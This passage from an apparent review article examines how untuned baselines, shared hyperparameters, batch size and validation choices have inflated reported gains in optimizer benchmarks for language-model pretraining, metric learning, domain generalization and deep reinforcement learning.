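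3. They fitted a formula that predicts each remaining hyperparameter from model size and training length, and used it to set up the 1.2-billion-parameter runs. To check it, they ran a full search for AdamW at that size. The predicted settings came within 0.003 of the best loss.

Coordinate descent can miss improvements that require changing two hyperparameters together. For example, making Adam imitate momentum requires changing both ε and the learning rate. Coordinate descent is still far more tuning than most baselines get.

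Many papers copy their AdamW settings, including a peak learning rate of 0.0006, from the recipe for OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3. Wen and colleagues found that tuning the learning rate alone made AdamW almost twice as fast as this recipe. A new optimizer could therefore be almost twice as fast as the copied baseline without being any better than a tuned AdamW. In their search on a model with 300 million parameters, AdamW's best learning rate was 0.008, more than ten times the copied value.

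Giving optimizers the same settings doesn't make a comparison fair. The best weight decay was about 0.1 for AdamW, 0.5 for Kron and 0.6 for Lion, so a shared value of 0.1 handicaps Kron and Lion. Small tuning errors can also change the result. In one comparison with a 520-million-parameter model, doubling SOAP's learning rate from its best value erased its lead over MARS, a scalar optimizer.

Xin (2026), in *Tune the Baseline First*, measured how much of one reported gain came from using the same settings for both methods. The new method was a version of Muon whose weight decay weakens as the learning rate falls. When both versions used the same learning rate and weight decay, the new one's advantage over ordinary Muon was equivalent to a 1.52-fold saving in compute. After Xin tuned these settings for each version, the saving was 1.03-fold. The shared product of learning rate and weight decay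 had been too high for both versions, but it hurt ordinary Muon much more, because ordinary Muon's best value was about a fifth as large. The models were tiny, with at most 15 million parameters active for any one token. The advantage that remained after tuning grew with model size, although Xin ran only one seed at each of the two larger sizes.

A shared setting outside the optimizer can also affect the measured lead. In *Muon in Vision Transformers*, Southworth, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained plant-image classifiers under four recipes for altering the training images and labels. Under the heaviest recipe, which was Muon's best and AdamW's worst, Muon's accuracy averaged over species was 21.4 points higher than AdamW's. When each optimizer used its own best recipe, the lead was 8.8 points.

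A baseline can also be well tuned for an unusual setup. The developers of Sophia, a 2023 optimizer, tuned AdamW's learning rate, but their code did not fully shuffle the training data. According to Wen and colleagues, this made AdamW's best learning rate much lower than it would be with proper shuffling. In Wen and colleagues' setup, Sophia gave no significant speedup on models with fewer than 500 million parameters.

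### Gains that change with size and training length

The highest speedup over the tuned AdamW was about 1.4, on the smallest models, and the matrix-based optimizers consistently beat the scalar ones. At 1.2 billion parameters, the speedups of Muon and SOAP had fallen to about 1.1, and NAdamW, a scalar optimizer that slightly changes AdamW's momentum, did about as well. The remaining gain did not show up in standard language tests. After the longest training, AdamW averaged 67.15 percent across ten of them and Muon averaged 66.98 percent.

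Rankings also shifted with the length of training. These are the final losses that Wen and colleagues report for four optimizers on the 130-million-parameter model:

| Optimizer | 2 billion tokens | 5 billion | 10 billion | 21 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 3.464 | 3.369 | 3.296 | 3.240 |
| Kron | 3.492 | 3.389 | 3.307 | 3.239 |
| NAdamW | 3.531 | 3.394 | 3.319 | 3.251 |
| MARS | 3.537 | 3.396 | 3.323 | 3.247 |

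Wen and colleagues conclude that Muon is best for shorter training and that SOAP and Kron overtake it at eight times the Chinchilla ratio. Kron clearly caught up on this model, but its final lead of 0.001 is smaller than the 0.003 they required before accepting a new hyperparameter value, so it's better to call this a tie. They have stronger evidence for SOAP, which also beat Muon on models with 130 million and 300 million parameters at sixteen times the ratio.

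The loss gaps in the table narrow with longer training, but the matrix-based optimizers' estimated speedups over AdamW grow. AdamW's loss curve flattens as training goes on, so AdamW needs more and more extra tokens to close even a small gap.

Comparing optimizers before training has finished can rank them wrongly, because loss curves often cross when the learning rate falls toward the end of a run. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) shows this with two AdamW runs that share a learning-rate schedule, only one of which uses weight decay. Weight decay keeps the weights small, so each step changes them by a larger proportion. These larger relative steps make faster progress but also make the weights fluctuate more, which raises the loss. The run with weight decay is therefore behind before the learning rate falls, but it finishes ahead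 once the fluctuations shrink.

### A second benchmark with a different order

Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi trained about 2,900 models for *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), using roughly 30,000 hours of GPU time. The paper came out in the same month as the first *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers* paper. On their largest model, with 720 million parameters, AdEMAMix and MARS performed best, both ahead of Muon. AdEMAMix is AdamW with a second, slower running average of gradients. MARS adjusts each gradient according to how it has changed since the previous step.

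The two benchmarks conflict only on whether MARS beats Muon, because Wen and colleagues did not test AdEMAMix. Muon also has more than one version, and Semenov and colleagues found that one with weight decay on all parameters did much better than the original.

Wen and colleagues attribute the disagreement to differences in batch size and learning-rate sweeps. Semenov and colleagues' results support the batch-size explanation. On a 124-million-parameter model, MARS did poorly with batches of 16,000 tokens, improved at 131,000, and was second only to AdEMAMix at 262,000. The ranking that put MARS ahead of Muon came from runs with batches of a million tokens.

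AlgoPerf, a benchmark of training methods, doesn't vary the batch size. To test its effect, Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026), in *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, trained a small language model on 1.7 billion tokens with five optimizers, retuning each one at every batch size. SOAP was best from 128,000 to a million tokens per batch, but at two million it dropped to third and Shampoo came first. Muon beat Shampoo by 0.0035 at 512,000 tokens and lost to it by 0.0037 at two million. Because the total number of tokens was fixed, larger batches also meant fewer updates (fewer than 900 at the largest size), so the results combine the effects of batch size and number of updates.

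An optimizer ranking from careful tuning at one batch size therefore may not hold at another. There is also no reliable rule for adapting hyperparameters to a new batch size. Dang and colleagues tried 216 such rules for Muon in language modeling and 648 on an image task. The best rule differed between the two tasks and between batch sizes within a task.

The evidence about learning rates is weaker. Semenov and colleagues tuned each optimizer at close to the Chinchilla ratio and generally kept those settings for longer runs, though they acknowledge that the best settings can change. When they retuned the 124-million-parameter model for longer training, AdamW did better with a β₂ of 0.999 than with the widely used 0.95. Settings tuned for shorter runs could have distorted their rankings for long runs, but are less likely to explain the rankings at the length they tuned for.

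Batch size could plausibly explain the disagreement over MARS and Muon, but the evidence is indirect. Dang and colleagues tested neither MARS nor AdEMAMix. Settling the question would take a similar experiment that runs MARS and Muon in the same code and retunes both at each batch size.

### Is the shrinking gain a tuning effect?

Qiu and colleagues argue that the gain over AdamW shrank because researchers transferred hyperparameters to larger models incorrectly. They tuned AdamW, Muon, SOAP and Shampoo extensively on a 190-million-parameter model, then used mathematical rules to set the learning rate and weight decay for models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The other three optimizers, all matrix-based, kept a speedup of about 1.4 times over AdamW at every size. When Qiu and colleagues instead used the same settings at every size, the speedup quickly disappeared.

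Their learning-rate rule comes from an approach called μP (maximal update parameterization), which aims to make each step change a layer's output by the same amount however wide the layer is. Consider a layer with d inputs:

1. Adam changes each weight by roughly α. The changes feeding into one output tend to add up instead of canceling, so the output moves by about αd.
2. Keeping that movement constant requires α to fall in proportion to 1/d.
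3. Muon fixes the singular values of the update, which limits how far the output can move. For a square matrix, the same α therefore works at any width.

Weight decay needs a separate rule. Qiu and colleagues found that the best fraction to remove at each step, αλ, also falls roughly as 1/d. With AdamW, λ can stay constant because α is already falling. Muon's α stays constant, so λ has to fall. Keeping λ constant with Muon therefore gives wide models too much weight decay, and the error grows with the model. When Qiu and colleagues scaled both Muon's learning rate and the fraction removed as 1/d, which works well for AdamW, Muon's speedup at 1.4 billion parameters fell below 1.1.

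This could account for some of the decline that Wen and colleagues measured. They stopped tuning Muon's weight decay after the first phase because a single value had come within 0.0064 of the best loss in all six settings. On their fitted curve for AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters, lowering the loss by 0.0064 takes about 7 percent more tokens at the Chinchilla ratio and 13 percent more at eight times that ratio, which is comparable to Muon's whole measured gain of about 10 percent. Their full search at 1.2 billion parameters also covered only AdamW, so it could not have revealed a problem with Muon's hyperparameters.

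Qiu and colleagues checked their rules on the larger models by doubling and halving the learning rate and weight decay, and none of these changes improved the results. They ran the same check for AdamW, so the comparison looks fair. However, in their speedup tests they used small batches of about 120,000 tokens and trained at about the Chinchilla ratio, so it is unclear whether the 1.4x speedup would hold for longer training.

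Wen, Dang and colleagues, whose team overlaps with the one behind the original benchmark, also blame weight decay and propose replacing it. Many weight matrices in a modern Transformer feed into a normalization step, which rescales its input. Doubling such a matrix has almost no effect on the model's output, so only the matrix's direction matters. Weight decay then mostly controls how far the matrix turns at each step, and in their analysis this depends on the product of learning rate and weight decay. Two AdamW runs with the same product, one with a learning rate of 0.002 and weight decay of 0.2 and the other with 0.004 and 0.1, had nearly identical loss curves.

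Their method, Hyperball, directly sets how far the weights turn at each step. It scales the optimizer's proposed update for each weight matrix to length αR, where R is the matrix's initial overall size, then applies the update and rescales the matrix back to R. It can be combined with Adam, Muon or other optimizers. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon with Hyperball was 20 to 30 percent faster than AdamW's fitted curve, while Muon with ordinary weight decay was about 10 percent faster. The abstract gives the 20 to 30 percent as a gain over "weight decay baselines", but the plotted comparison is with AdamW. Across large changes in width and depth, the best learning rate varied by a factor of about 1.4 with Hyperball, compared with 2 to 4 for AdamW and ordinary Muon.

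A more stable learning rate makes it harder to mistune a large model, which supports the view that tuning caused some of the decline. But Hyperball is a new optimizer, so we can't infer from its results how well ordinary Muon would do with better weight decay. Its advantage over ordinary Muon nearly disappears on a public benchmark where contributors compete to reach a target loss in as few steps as possible. There, a tuned Muon and Muon with Hyperball both needed 3,325 steps, with losses of 3.2790 and 3.2782. Hyperball helped Adam more, cutting the steps needed from 5,625 to 4,875, although the AdamW baseline was a single run.

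The dispute remains open but is now fairly narrow. Both Wen and colleagues and Qiu and colleagues found that Muon needs less training than a carefully tuned AdamW to reach the same loss at every size they tested, with a speedup well below twofold. For training at the Chinchilla ratio, Qiu and colleagues have the better evidence about weight decay, because they checked Muon's settings on the larger models. For longer training, Wen and colleagues' lower figure is still the main measurement, though their procedure may have understated Muon's gain.

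### Models beyond two billion parameters

Wen and colleagues fitted a formula to each optimizer's results and predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW on a still larger model, with 7 billion parameters, at the Chinchilla ratio. This prediction deserves little weight because the two formulas give a gap of about 0.002, which is smaller than their errors on the results they were fitted to (0.003 for AdamW and 0.005 for Muon).

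Fitting a separate formula to each optimizer also gives unstable coefficients. In *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers*, Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026) fitted formulas of the same kind to models with 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters, then refitted them with one run left out at a time. One coefficient for AdamW was 4,966 with a standard deviation of 4,612. Very different coefficients fitted the existing runs about equally well, so they are a poor guide to how optimizers compare at larger sizes. Volkova and colleagues recommend fitting the exponents once, on AdamW, and then estimating only two numbers for each rival, which are the factors by which it effectively multiplies the model size and the amount of data.

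Direct comparisons at larger sizes favor Muon, but those comparisons involved much less tuning. Wen, Dang and colleagues report that an 8-billion-parameter model trained with Muon and Hyperball finished with a loss 0.04 lower than one trained with AdamW, with settings chosen manually for both runs.

Khona, Vavre and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) found in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* that Muon and SOAP consistently beat AdamW when training models with 8 to 72 billion parameters on 1 to 3 trillion tokens. With equal batch sizes, a 30-billion-parameter model averaged 82.5 percent on mathematics tests when trained with Muon and 79.7 percent with AdamW, while the coding averages were the same. Instead of tuning each optimizer separately, the team chose learning rates that gave the optimizers updates of similar size and used a weight decay of 0.1 throughout. Qiu and colleagues consider this learning-rate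 rule wrong for Muon as models get wider.

These shared settings may well have hurt Muon's performance, in which case its true lead would be larger. But the batches contained at least 25 million tokens, and Khona and colleagues found that AdamW gets worse as batches grow beyond that size, while Muon holds up well. Some of Muon's lead may therefore come from the batch size, and the lead might shrink if the same model were trained with smaller batches.

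## Metric learning and domain generalization: what the validation data decide

A comparison between tuned methods also depends on the data used to choose the settings. In metric learning, many researchers chose settings and checkpoints on the test set, although they could have set aside validation data. Choosing validation data is harder in domain generalization, because the models have to work on a kind of data that is unavailable during training. In both fields, newer methods lost much of their reported lead when other researchers reran the comparisons.

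### What metric learning does

A metric-learning model converts each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that gives its position in a space. Training moves images of the same class closer together and images of different classes farther apart. An image-search system can then return the stored images nearest to a new one. This can work even for classes absent from the training data, and the standard benchmarks test whether it does. CUB200, for example, contains 11,788 photographs of 200 kinds of bird. Researchers train on the first 100 kinds and test on the other 100.

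Metric-learning methods differ mainly in the loss they minimize. The contrastive loss, which dates from 2006, uses pairs of images:

L = [d_p − m_pos]₊ + [m_neg − d_n]₊

Here d_p is the distance between two images of the same class, d_n is the distance between two images of different classes, and [x]₊ is x when x is positive and zero otherwise. The loss penalizes same-class pairs that are farther apart than m_pos and different-class pairs that are closer than m_neg.

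The triplet loss uses three images at a time: an anchor, a "positive" from the same class and a "negative" from another class.

L = [d_ap − d_an + m]₊

The negative must be farther from the anchor than the positive by at least the margin m. If m is 0.1 and the positive is at a distance of 0.5, a negative at 0.55 gives a loss of 0.05, and a negative at 0.7 gives no loss. Only the difference between the distances matters, so a class whose members look very different from one another can stay spread out.

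Several newer losses instead learn a reference direction for each class and push each embedding toward its own class's direction. CosFace (2018) and ArcFace (2019), both developed for face recognition, also require a margin over the other classes. The usual score is Precision@1, the percentage of test images whose nearest neighbor belongs to the same class.

### How the old losses came to look weak

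*A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) examined the papers behind a steep rise in reported accuracy. Many reported accuracy more than twice that of the contrastive loss and nearly 50 percent higher than that of the triplet loss.

Most of the researchers had no validation set. They trained on half the classes, measured accuracy on the other half at regular intervals during training, and reported the highest value. They also tuned hyperparameters on the test set. This inflates scores but doesn't necessarily change rankings, as Fregonara and colleagues found when they chose every model's settings on test data. In metric learning, however, researchers did not give the baselines equal treatment.

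Many researchers copied baseline scores from earlier papers instead of running the old losses themselves. Musgrave and colleagues traced some of the low scores to their apparent origin, a 2016 paper whose code used only a small fraction of the possible pairs or triplets in each training batch. From a batch of N images, it formed N/2 pairs or N/3 triplets. A batch of 32 images, with four from each of eight classes, contains 496 possible pairs and 2,688 possible triplets. The 2016 code would have used 16 of the pairs or about 10 of the triplets. It also set the triplet margin to 1, although the best value is usually around 0.1.

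The methods being compared also used different networks. Researchers usually start from a network pretrained to classify ImageNet photographs, and some of these networks are much better starting points than others. Before any metric learning, GoogLeNet scored 41.1 percent on CUB200, ResNet50 scored 48.7 and BN-Inception scored 51.1. One widely cited 2017 paper used ResNet50 and compared its results with those of methods that had used GoogLeNet, so it started almost 8 points ahead. The code for a 2019 paper froze some parameters of the pretrained network, which the paper didn't mention. According to a comment in the code, this added 2 points on CUB200.

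### Rerunning the losses with a validation set

Musgrave and colleagues tested 13 losses on three datasets, using BN-Inception and the same image processing for all of them. They also tested one of the losses a second time with a rule for picking informative pairs. For each loss, they followed these steps:

1. They divided the training classes into four groups, trained on three and validated on the fourth, and rotated until each group had served for validation. The validation classes were therefore always new to the model, as the test classes would be.
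2. They ran 50 rounds of Bayesian optimization to find the settings with the best average validation accuracy.
3. They repeated the training 10 times with those settings and scored the models on the test classes. In the main results, they joined the 128-number embeddings from the four models into one embedding of 512 numbers.

These are the Precision@1 scores, in percent, for six of the losses. The 95 percent confidence intervals extend about half a point or less in each direction.

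| Loss | Year | CUB200 | Cars196 | Stanford Online Products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2006 | 68.1 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Triplet | 2006 | 64.2 | 79.1 | 72.7 |
| Margin | 2017 | 63.6 | 81.2 | 71.0 |
| CosFace | 2018 | 67.3 | 85.5 | 75.8 |
| ArcFace | 2019 | 67.5 | 85.4 | 76.2 |
| FastAP | 2019 | 63.2 | 78.5 | 72.6 |

On CUB200, the contrastive loss, published 14 years earlier, had the highest Precision@1 of all the losses. Its lead doesn't mean much because it depended on the scoring method. CosFace was slightly ahead on a score that also counts how highly the other images of the right class rank, and ArcFace was slightly ahead when the four embeddings were scored separately.

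CosFace and ArcFace still beat the contrastive loss by about 3 to 4 points on Cars196 and Stanford Online Products, a gap far larger than the confidence intervals. On Cars196, switching from the contrastive loss to CosFace removes about a fifth of the errors. Musgrave and colleagues call the field's real progress "marginal at best", which is more accurate for CUB200 than for Cars196.

The rerun fixed several problems at once, so it doesn't show how much each one contributed. The weak baselines probably contributed most, because the few points that Fregonara and colleagues gained by choosing settings on the test set could not make one loss look twice as accurate as another.

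### What the rerun held fixed

Musgrave and colleagues tuned the hyperparameters of each loss, but they trained the network with the same learning rate, 0.000001, for every loss. Losses that learn weights of their own, such as ArcFace, had a second learning rate for those weights, which the search did tune. A shared network rate favors the losses it suits, and the results don't show which those are. The optimizer, RMSProp, reduces the problem somewhat because it is adaptive, so a loss doesn't get larger steps just because its gradients are larger.

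FastAP scored low in the table because of the shared batch size of 32. With batches of 256, it improved greatly on CUB200 and did about as well as the other losses.

Other comparisons under equal conditions support the general finding but not the exact ranking of methods. *Unbiased Evaluation of Deep Metric Learning Algorithms* (Fehervari, Ravichandran and Appalaraju, 2019) had already found that some older methods did much better than expected and some newer ones much worse. *Revisiting Training Strategies and Generalization Performance in Deep Metric Learning* (Roth, Milbich and colleagues, 2020) compared 14 losses using ResNet50, with small grid searches around each loss's published settings and five runs per loss. It also found that the losses performed much more similarly than the literature suggested, although Musgrave and colleagues point out that this study did not address test-set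 feedback.

In 2020, Roth and colleagues found the margin loss 1.6 points ahead of the contrastive loss on CUB200, while Musgrave and colleagues found it 4.5 points behind. The two studies used different networks, optimizers and learning rates, but the choice of training pairs is a likely reason for the different results. The margin loss was proposed together with distance-weighted sampling, which picks negatives from a wide range of distances. Roth and colleagues used this sampling for both losses, while Musgrave and colleagues tested the margin loss without it.

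Sampling can matter more than the choice of loss. In Roth and colleagues' experiments, the triplet loss scored 58.5 percent on CUB200 with random triplets and 62.9 percent with distance-weighted ones. On Cars196 the scores were 70.6 and 79.1 percent, a larger difference than that between the contrastive loss and ArcFace. Describing a baseline as "triplet loss" is therefore too vague unless the researcher also states how the triplets were chosen.

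Joining four models also seems to have helped the contrastive loss. DeMoor and Prevost (2024), in *Realigned Softmax Warping for Deep Metric Learning*, repeated most of the 2020 protocol with ResNet50 on CUB200. With four joined models, the contrastive loss scored 66.3 percent and CosFace scored 67.1. When they trained single models with 512-dimensional embeddings on all the training classes, the contrastive loss scored 63.0 percent and CosFace scored 66.8.

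This second comparison also has a weakness. It left no classes for validation, so DeMoor and Prevost reused the settings they had tuned for the smaller embeddings and estimated how long to train. On Cars196, one loss scored 89.6 percent with four joined models but 61.4 percent with a single model. A drop that large probably means the old settings no longer suited the model, which could also explain some of the contrastive loss's smaller drop.

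Kobs, Steininger and colleagues (2022), in *Do Different Deep Metric Learning Losses Lead to Similar Learned Features?*, compared 14 pretrained models that performed similarly and found that the losses had led them to learn different visual features. Someone choosing a loss for a particular use may therefore have reasons to prefer one over another even when their benchmark scores are similar.

### Choosing a model for data nobody has seen

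In metric learning, holding out some of the training classes gives a reasonable validation set. Domain generalization aims to train a model on several domains, which are sources or styles of data, and have it do well on a new one. It has no equally good substitute for data from the new domain. The PACS dataset, for example, contains 9,991 images of seven kinds of object in four styles: photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. Researchers train on three styles and test on the fourth.

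The baseline is ordinary training, which this field calls empirical risk minimization (ERM). It minimizes the average loss over the pooled training domains. Specialized methods try to make the model rely on features that hold in every domain. For instance, invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for features for which the same final classifier is best in every training domain, and CORAL matches the averages and correlations of the features across domains.

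Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, pointed out that researchers chose hyperparameters in inconsistent ways and that some didn't say how they had done it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz defined three selection rules. With sketches as the test domain, they work as follows:

- **Training-domain validation.** Reserve 20 percent of the photographs, paintings and cartoons, and pick the model that is most accurate on these images together. This assumes that sketches are similar to the training images.
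- **Leave-one-domain-out validation.** For each setting, train one model without photographs, one without paintings and one without cartoons, and test each on the style it has not seen. Pick the setting with the best average and retrain on all three styles. This assumes that moving to sketches is like moving between the training styles.
- **Oracle selection.** Pick the model that is most accurate on a reserved set of sketches. A real user would not have these, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not accept this rule as valid benchmarking. They included it with a limit of 20 looks at the sketches, one for each setting, and considered only the final checkpoint of each run.

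### Ordinary training against specialized methods

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a benchmark called DomainBed and used it to compare ERM with eight specialized methods on seven image datasets. Each method had 20 trials of random search for every test domain. They repeated the whole study three times with new settings, starting weights and data splits, because a method can win through a lucky search as well as a lucky seed. In total they trained 45,900 networks.

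These are the average test accuracies for ERM and four of the other methods, in percent:

| Method | Training-domain validation | Leave-one-domain-out | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 |
| MMD | 66.8 | 64.7 | 69.4 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 |
| DANN | 66.4 | 61.2 | 68.2 |

No method beat ERM's average by more than one point under any rule. ERM's average ranged from 63.8 to 68.9 across the rules, so changing the rule had a larger effect than changing the method.

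IRM trailed ERM by 1.0 point with training-domain validation and led it by 0.3 points with oracle selection. This reversal comes entirely from Colored MNIST, an artificial dataset of handwritten digits in which color helps predict the label, but the relationship changes between domains. On this dataset, IRM scored 51.8 percent and ERM 52.0 percent with training-domain validation, while IRM scored 70.2 percent and ERM 58.5 percent with oracle selection. A model that relies on color does well on validation images from the training domains, so training-domain validation tends to pick the kind of model IRM is meant to avoid. On the other six datasets, IRM averaged 1.8 points less than ERM even with oracle selection.

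Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a domain generalization method is incomplete until its developers specify how to choose its hyperparameters. Any selection rule must assume something about how the new domain relates to the old ones. Each method already makes such an assumption, so its developers are best placed to supply a rule that fits. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also want researchers to label oracle results clearly and never compare them with baselines tuned without an oracle.

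ERM also beat the best previously published results on four datasets, for example by 85.7 to 84.5 percent on PACS. This is weaker evidence than the rerun because the comparison favored ERM. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used ResNet-50, while most earlier work on PACS had used the smaller ResNet-18, and they altered the training images more heavily. They acknowledge this and say that the other methods might also improve with the same techniques.

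The rerun itself may slightly favor ERM, because specialized methods add hyperparameters, such as the strength of IRM's penalty, and 20 trials cover a larger search space less thoroughly.

### Later results and uneven practice

ERM has remained a strong baseline. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) describes it as hard to beat and cites similar findings on another benchmark, WILDS, and in federated learning, where the training data stay on separate devices. However, some newer methods have outperformed ERM on DomainBed. *Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) credits two of them, SWAD and MIRO, with state-of-the-art results.

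The same paper cites 2025 work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who attribute much of the apparent success of large pretrained models in this field to data contamination. If a model saw many sketches during pretraining, sketches aren't a new domain for it, even if later training leaves them out.

Researchers have not applied DomainBed's protocol consistently. *PGrad* (2023) tried 2 random settings per search instead of the protocol's 20. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) tried 20 but chose among them with the oracle rule. *HAROOD* (2025), a benchmark for recognizing people's activities from sensor data, includes both oracle selection and training-domain validation but warns that oracle selection is not a valid way to benchmark methods.

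The largest recent comparison also concerns activity recognition. In *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition*, Napoli and Borin (2026) ran more than 410,000 experiments on phone motion-sensor data, testing models on a dataset or body position missing from the training data. Alternative training objectives rarely beat ERM consistently. Combining an objective with a different pretraining method or a network change often did better, and the best combination beat ERM by 2.9 points across datasets and 4.9 points across body positions.

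These two figures are probably too high. Napoli and Borin chose checkpoints without using the target data, but then ranked 260 combinations by their accuracy on it, so the test data still influenced the later selection. The best of 260 noisy scores is likely to be partly due to luck. Luck is unlikely to explain the whole gain, though, because the ten leading combinations across datasets all included the same change to the network.

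They also measured how much accuracy is lost by choosing checkpoints without target data. For the ten best combinations that changed all three components, they compared the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy (validation selection) and the one from the same training run with the best target accuracy (oracle selection). Across datasets, the average gain over ERM was 2.3 points with validation selection and 4.3 with oracle selection. Across body positions, it was 2.0 and 7.6 points. For one of the four networks, the combinations scored 1.0 point below ERM with validation selection and 2.8 points above it with oracle selection.

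These oracle gains overstate what a better selection rule could achieve, because the checkpoint was chosen at the highest point of a fluctuating curve and that same point was reported as the result. DomainBed's oracle, by contrast, did not allow a choice among checkpoints.

### Can a better selection rule close the gap?

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization*, prove that no rule can always pick the best checkpoint from training-domain data alone, unless it assumes something about the new domain. Suppose two checkpoints give different answers for some image. The new domain could consist only of that image, with either checkpoint's answer as the correct label. The training data are identical in both cases, so any rule that uses only those data will sometimes choose wrongly.

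Real domains are less extreme than this, so a better rule for choosing a checkpoint might still help on average. Liu and colleagues keep the checkpoints within 0.5 points of the best validation accuracy and choose the one whose predicted probabilities are most reliable. In 360 training runs on two datasets that they had not used to develop the rule, it made the probabilities on the new domain somewhat more reliable. Accuracy rose by 0.2 points on average, with a 95 percent interval from −0.1 to 0.5, so the rule may not have improved accuracy.

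The accuracy requirement was essential because, without it, choosing checkpoints by calibration (how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy) selected the untrained model in about 95 percent of runs on one dataset. That model was right only about 2 percent of the time, but its confidence was also low, so it scored well on calibration. The selection score can cause similar problems in machine unlearning, where a model has to forget some things and retain the rest.

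A selection rule can be fitted to test data. *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* describes a rule that its author designed while looking at test results on two datasets. The rule keeps the 16 of 64 settings with the best training-domain validation scores, then uses leave-one-domain-out scores to pick the one that does well most evenly across domains. The author then tested the rule unchanged on two new datasets with 14 test domains.

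Compared with ordinary training-domain validation, the rule raised accuracy by an average of 0.1 points (95 percent interval, −0.7 to 1.0). It did better on five test domains and worse on nine. In all 14 cases, the setting it chose had looked more robust on the training domains.

The author also checked whether past test results could identify a good rule for choosing a model. For each of the four datasets, the author took the rule that did best out of ten on the other three and applied it to that dataset. Accuracy was on average 0.4 points lower than with training-domain validation. Training-domain validation therefore remains a reasonable default, even though it can pick the wrong model when a shortcut like color works in the training domains and fails in the new one.

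## Deep reinforcement learning: random seeds and tuned baselines

In reinforcement learning, a model called an agent learns by trial and error. At each step, the agent chooses an action according to its policy, a rule that gives every possible action a probability, and then receives a reward. Training adjusts the policy to increase the return, the total reward over one attempt at the task. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network usually computes the policy. Results vary a lot between runs because the agent's actions determine its training data. An agent that happens to try a good action early collects more examples of it, while another agent may never try it.

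*RLDISCOVER* (2026) uses a language model to design reinforcement-learning algorithms. In one of its tasks, driving an underpowered car up a hill, each run with the same algorithm and settings either solved the task, scoring about −130, or failed at exactly −200. The average was −178.6 over three seeds and −144.9 over ten.

### The same algorithm in different code

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) tested four popular algorithms (TRPO, PPO, DDPG and ACKTR) on simulated bodies that learn to move, such as the two-legged runner HalfCheetah and the one-legged Hopper. Each result was an average over five runs.

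Results depended heavily on the choice of code. With the same network and hyperparameters, TRPO averaged 1,939 on HalfCheetah in its original code, 834 in a second codebase and 205 in a third. PPO averaged 2,201, so its lead over TRPO ranged from about 260 points, which is within the noise, to about 2,000, depending on the TRPO code. The codebase that did worst on HalfCheetah did best on Hopper, so none of the three was consistently better.

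The choice of network mattered just as much. On Hopper, PPO scored 2,790 with a policy network of two 64-unit layers, but 61 with layers of 400 and 300 units. Updates to the larger network changed the policy about 33 times as much, so PPO probably needed a lower learning rate or a tighter limit on each update. TRPO scored 2,909 with the same large network. A researcher who gave both algorithms that network to make the comparison fair would have concluded that PPO hardly works.

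Some researchers multiply all rewards by a constant before training, often 0.1 for DDPG. Henderson and colleagues found that this could have a large effect, but that the effect was inconsistent across tasks. An overlapping team, Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues, had earlier got much higher returns on HalfCheetah without rescaling (*Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control*, 2017), although two previous papers had reported 0.1 as the best value.

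The ranking also depended on the task. DDPG came first on HalfCheetah and last on the other three tasks, all of which TRPO won. Larger benchmarks reduce this dependence but don't remove it. When Omi and colleagues drew random subsets of their 57 continuous-control datasets, the best algorithm on the subset differed from the best on all 57 in about 25 percent of subsets with 10 datasets and 15 percent of subsets with 20.

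### How much of PPO's lead came from code details

TRPO and PPO both limit how far each update can change the policy, because the training data come from the old policy and are a poor guide to a very different one. TRPO sets an explicit limit on the average difference between the old and new policies. PPO, a later and simpler method, uses the ratio

ρ = π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)

This ratio is the probability of action a in situation s under the new policy, divided by its probability under the old one. PPO clips the ratio to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, raising a good action's probability by more than 20 percent brings no further gain in the training objective.

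Many researchers credited this clipping for PPO's better scores. However, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, found nine other details in the standard PPO code that its paper barely described or left out, such as rescaling the rewards and lowering the learning rate during training. The TRPO baselines lacked them. Engstrom and colleagues trained both algorithms with and without these details, averaging over at least 80 agents for each result:

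| Algorithm | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the details | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without them | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with the details | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without them | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |

Earlier comparisons tested PPO with the details against TRPO without them. In these experiments, that comparison gives PPO a lead on every task. Adding the details to TRPO closes about half of that lead on Walker2d and 90 percent of it on Hopper. On Humanoid, it puts TRPO ahead by 224 points.

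Engstrom and colleagues conclude that the choice between the two algorithms has no significant effect once the details match. This is too strong, because the 95 percent confidence intervals for PPO and TRPO with the details do not overlap on Walker2d or Humanoid. The reversal on Humanoid is also not quite fair, because TRPO had a larger search space. Its search covered which details to use, while PPO used the standard set.

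They also removed the clipping from PPO and searched for the best combination of details. This version scored 2,867 on Walker2d, 2,371 on Hopper and 831 on Humanoid. It matched standard PPO on Humanoid, came close on Hopper and was about 13 percent worse on Walker2d. Clipping may therefore help on some tasks, but it doesn't explain most of PPO's reputation.

### How many seeds a comparison needs

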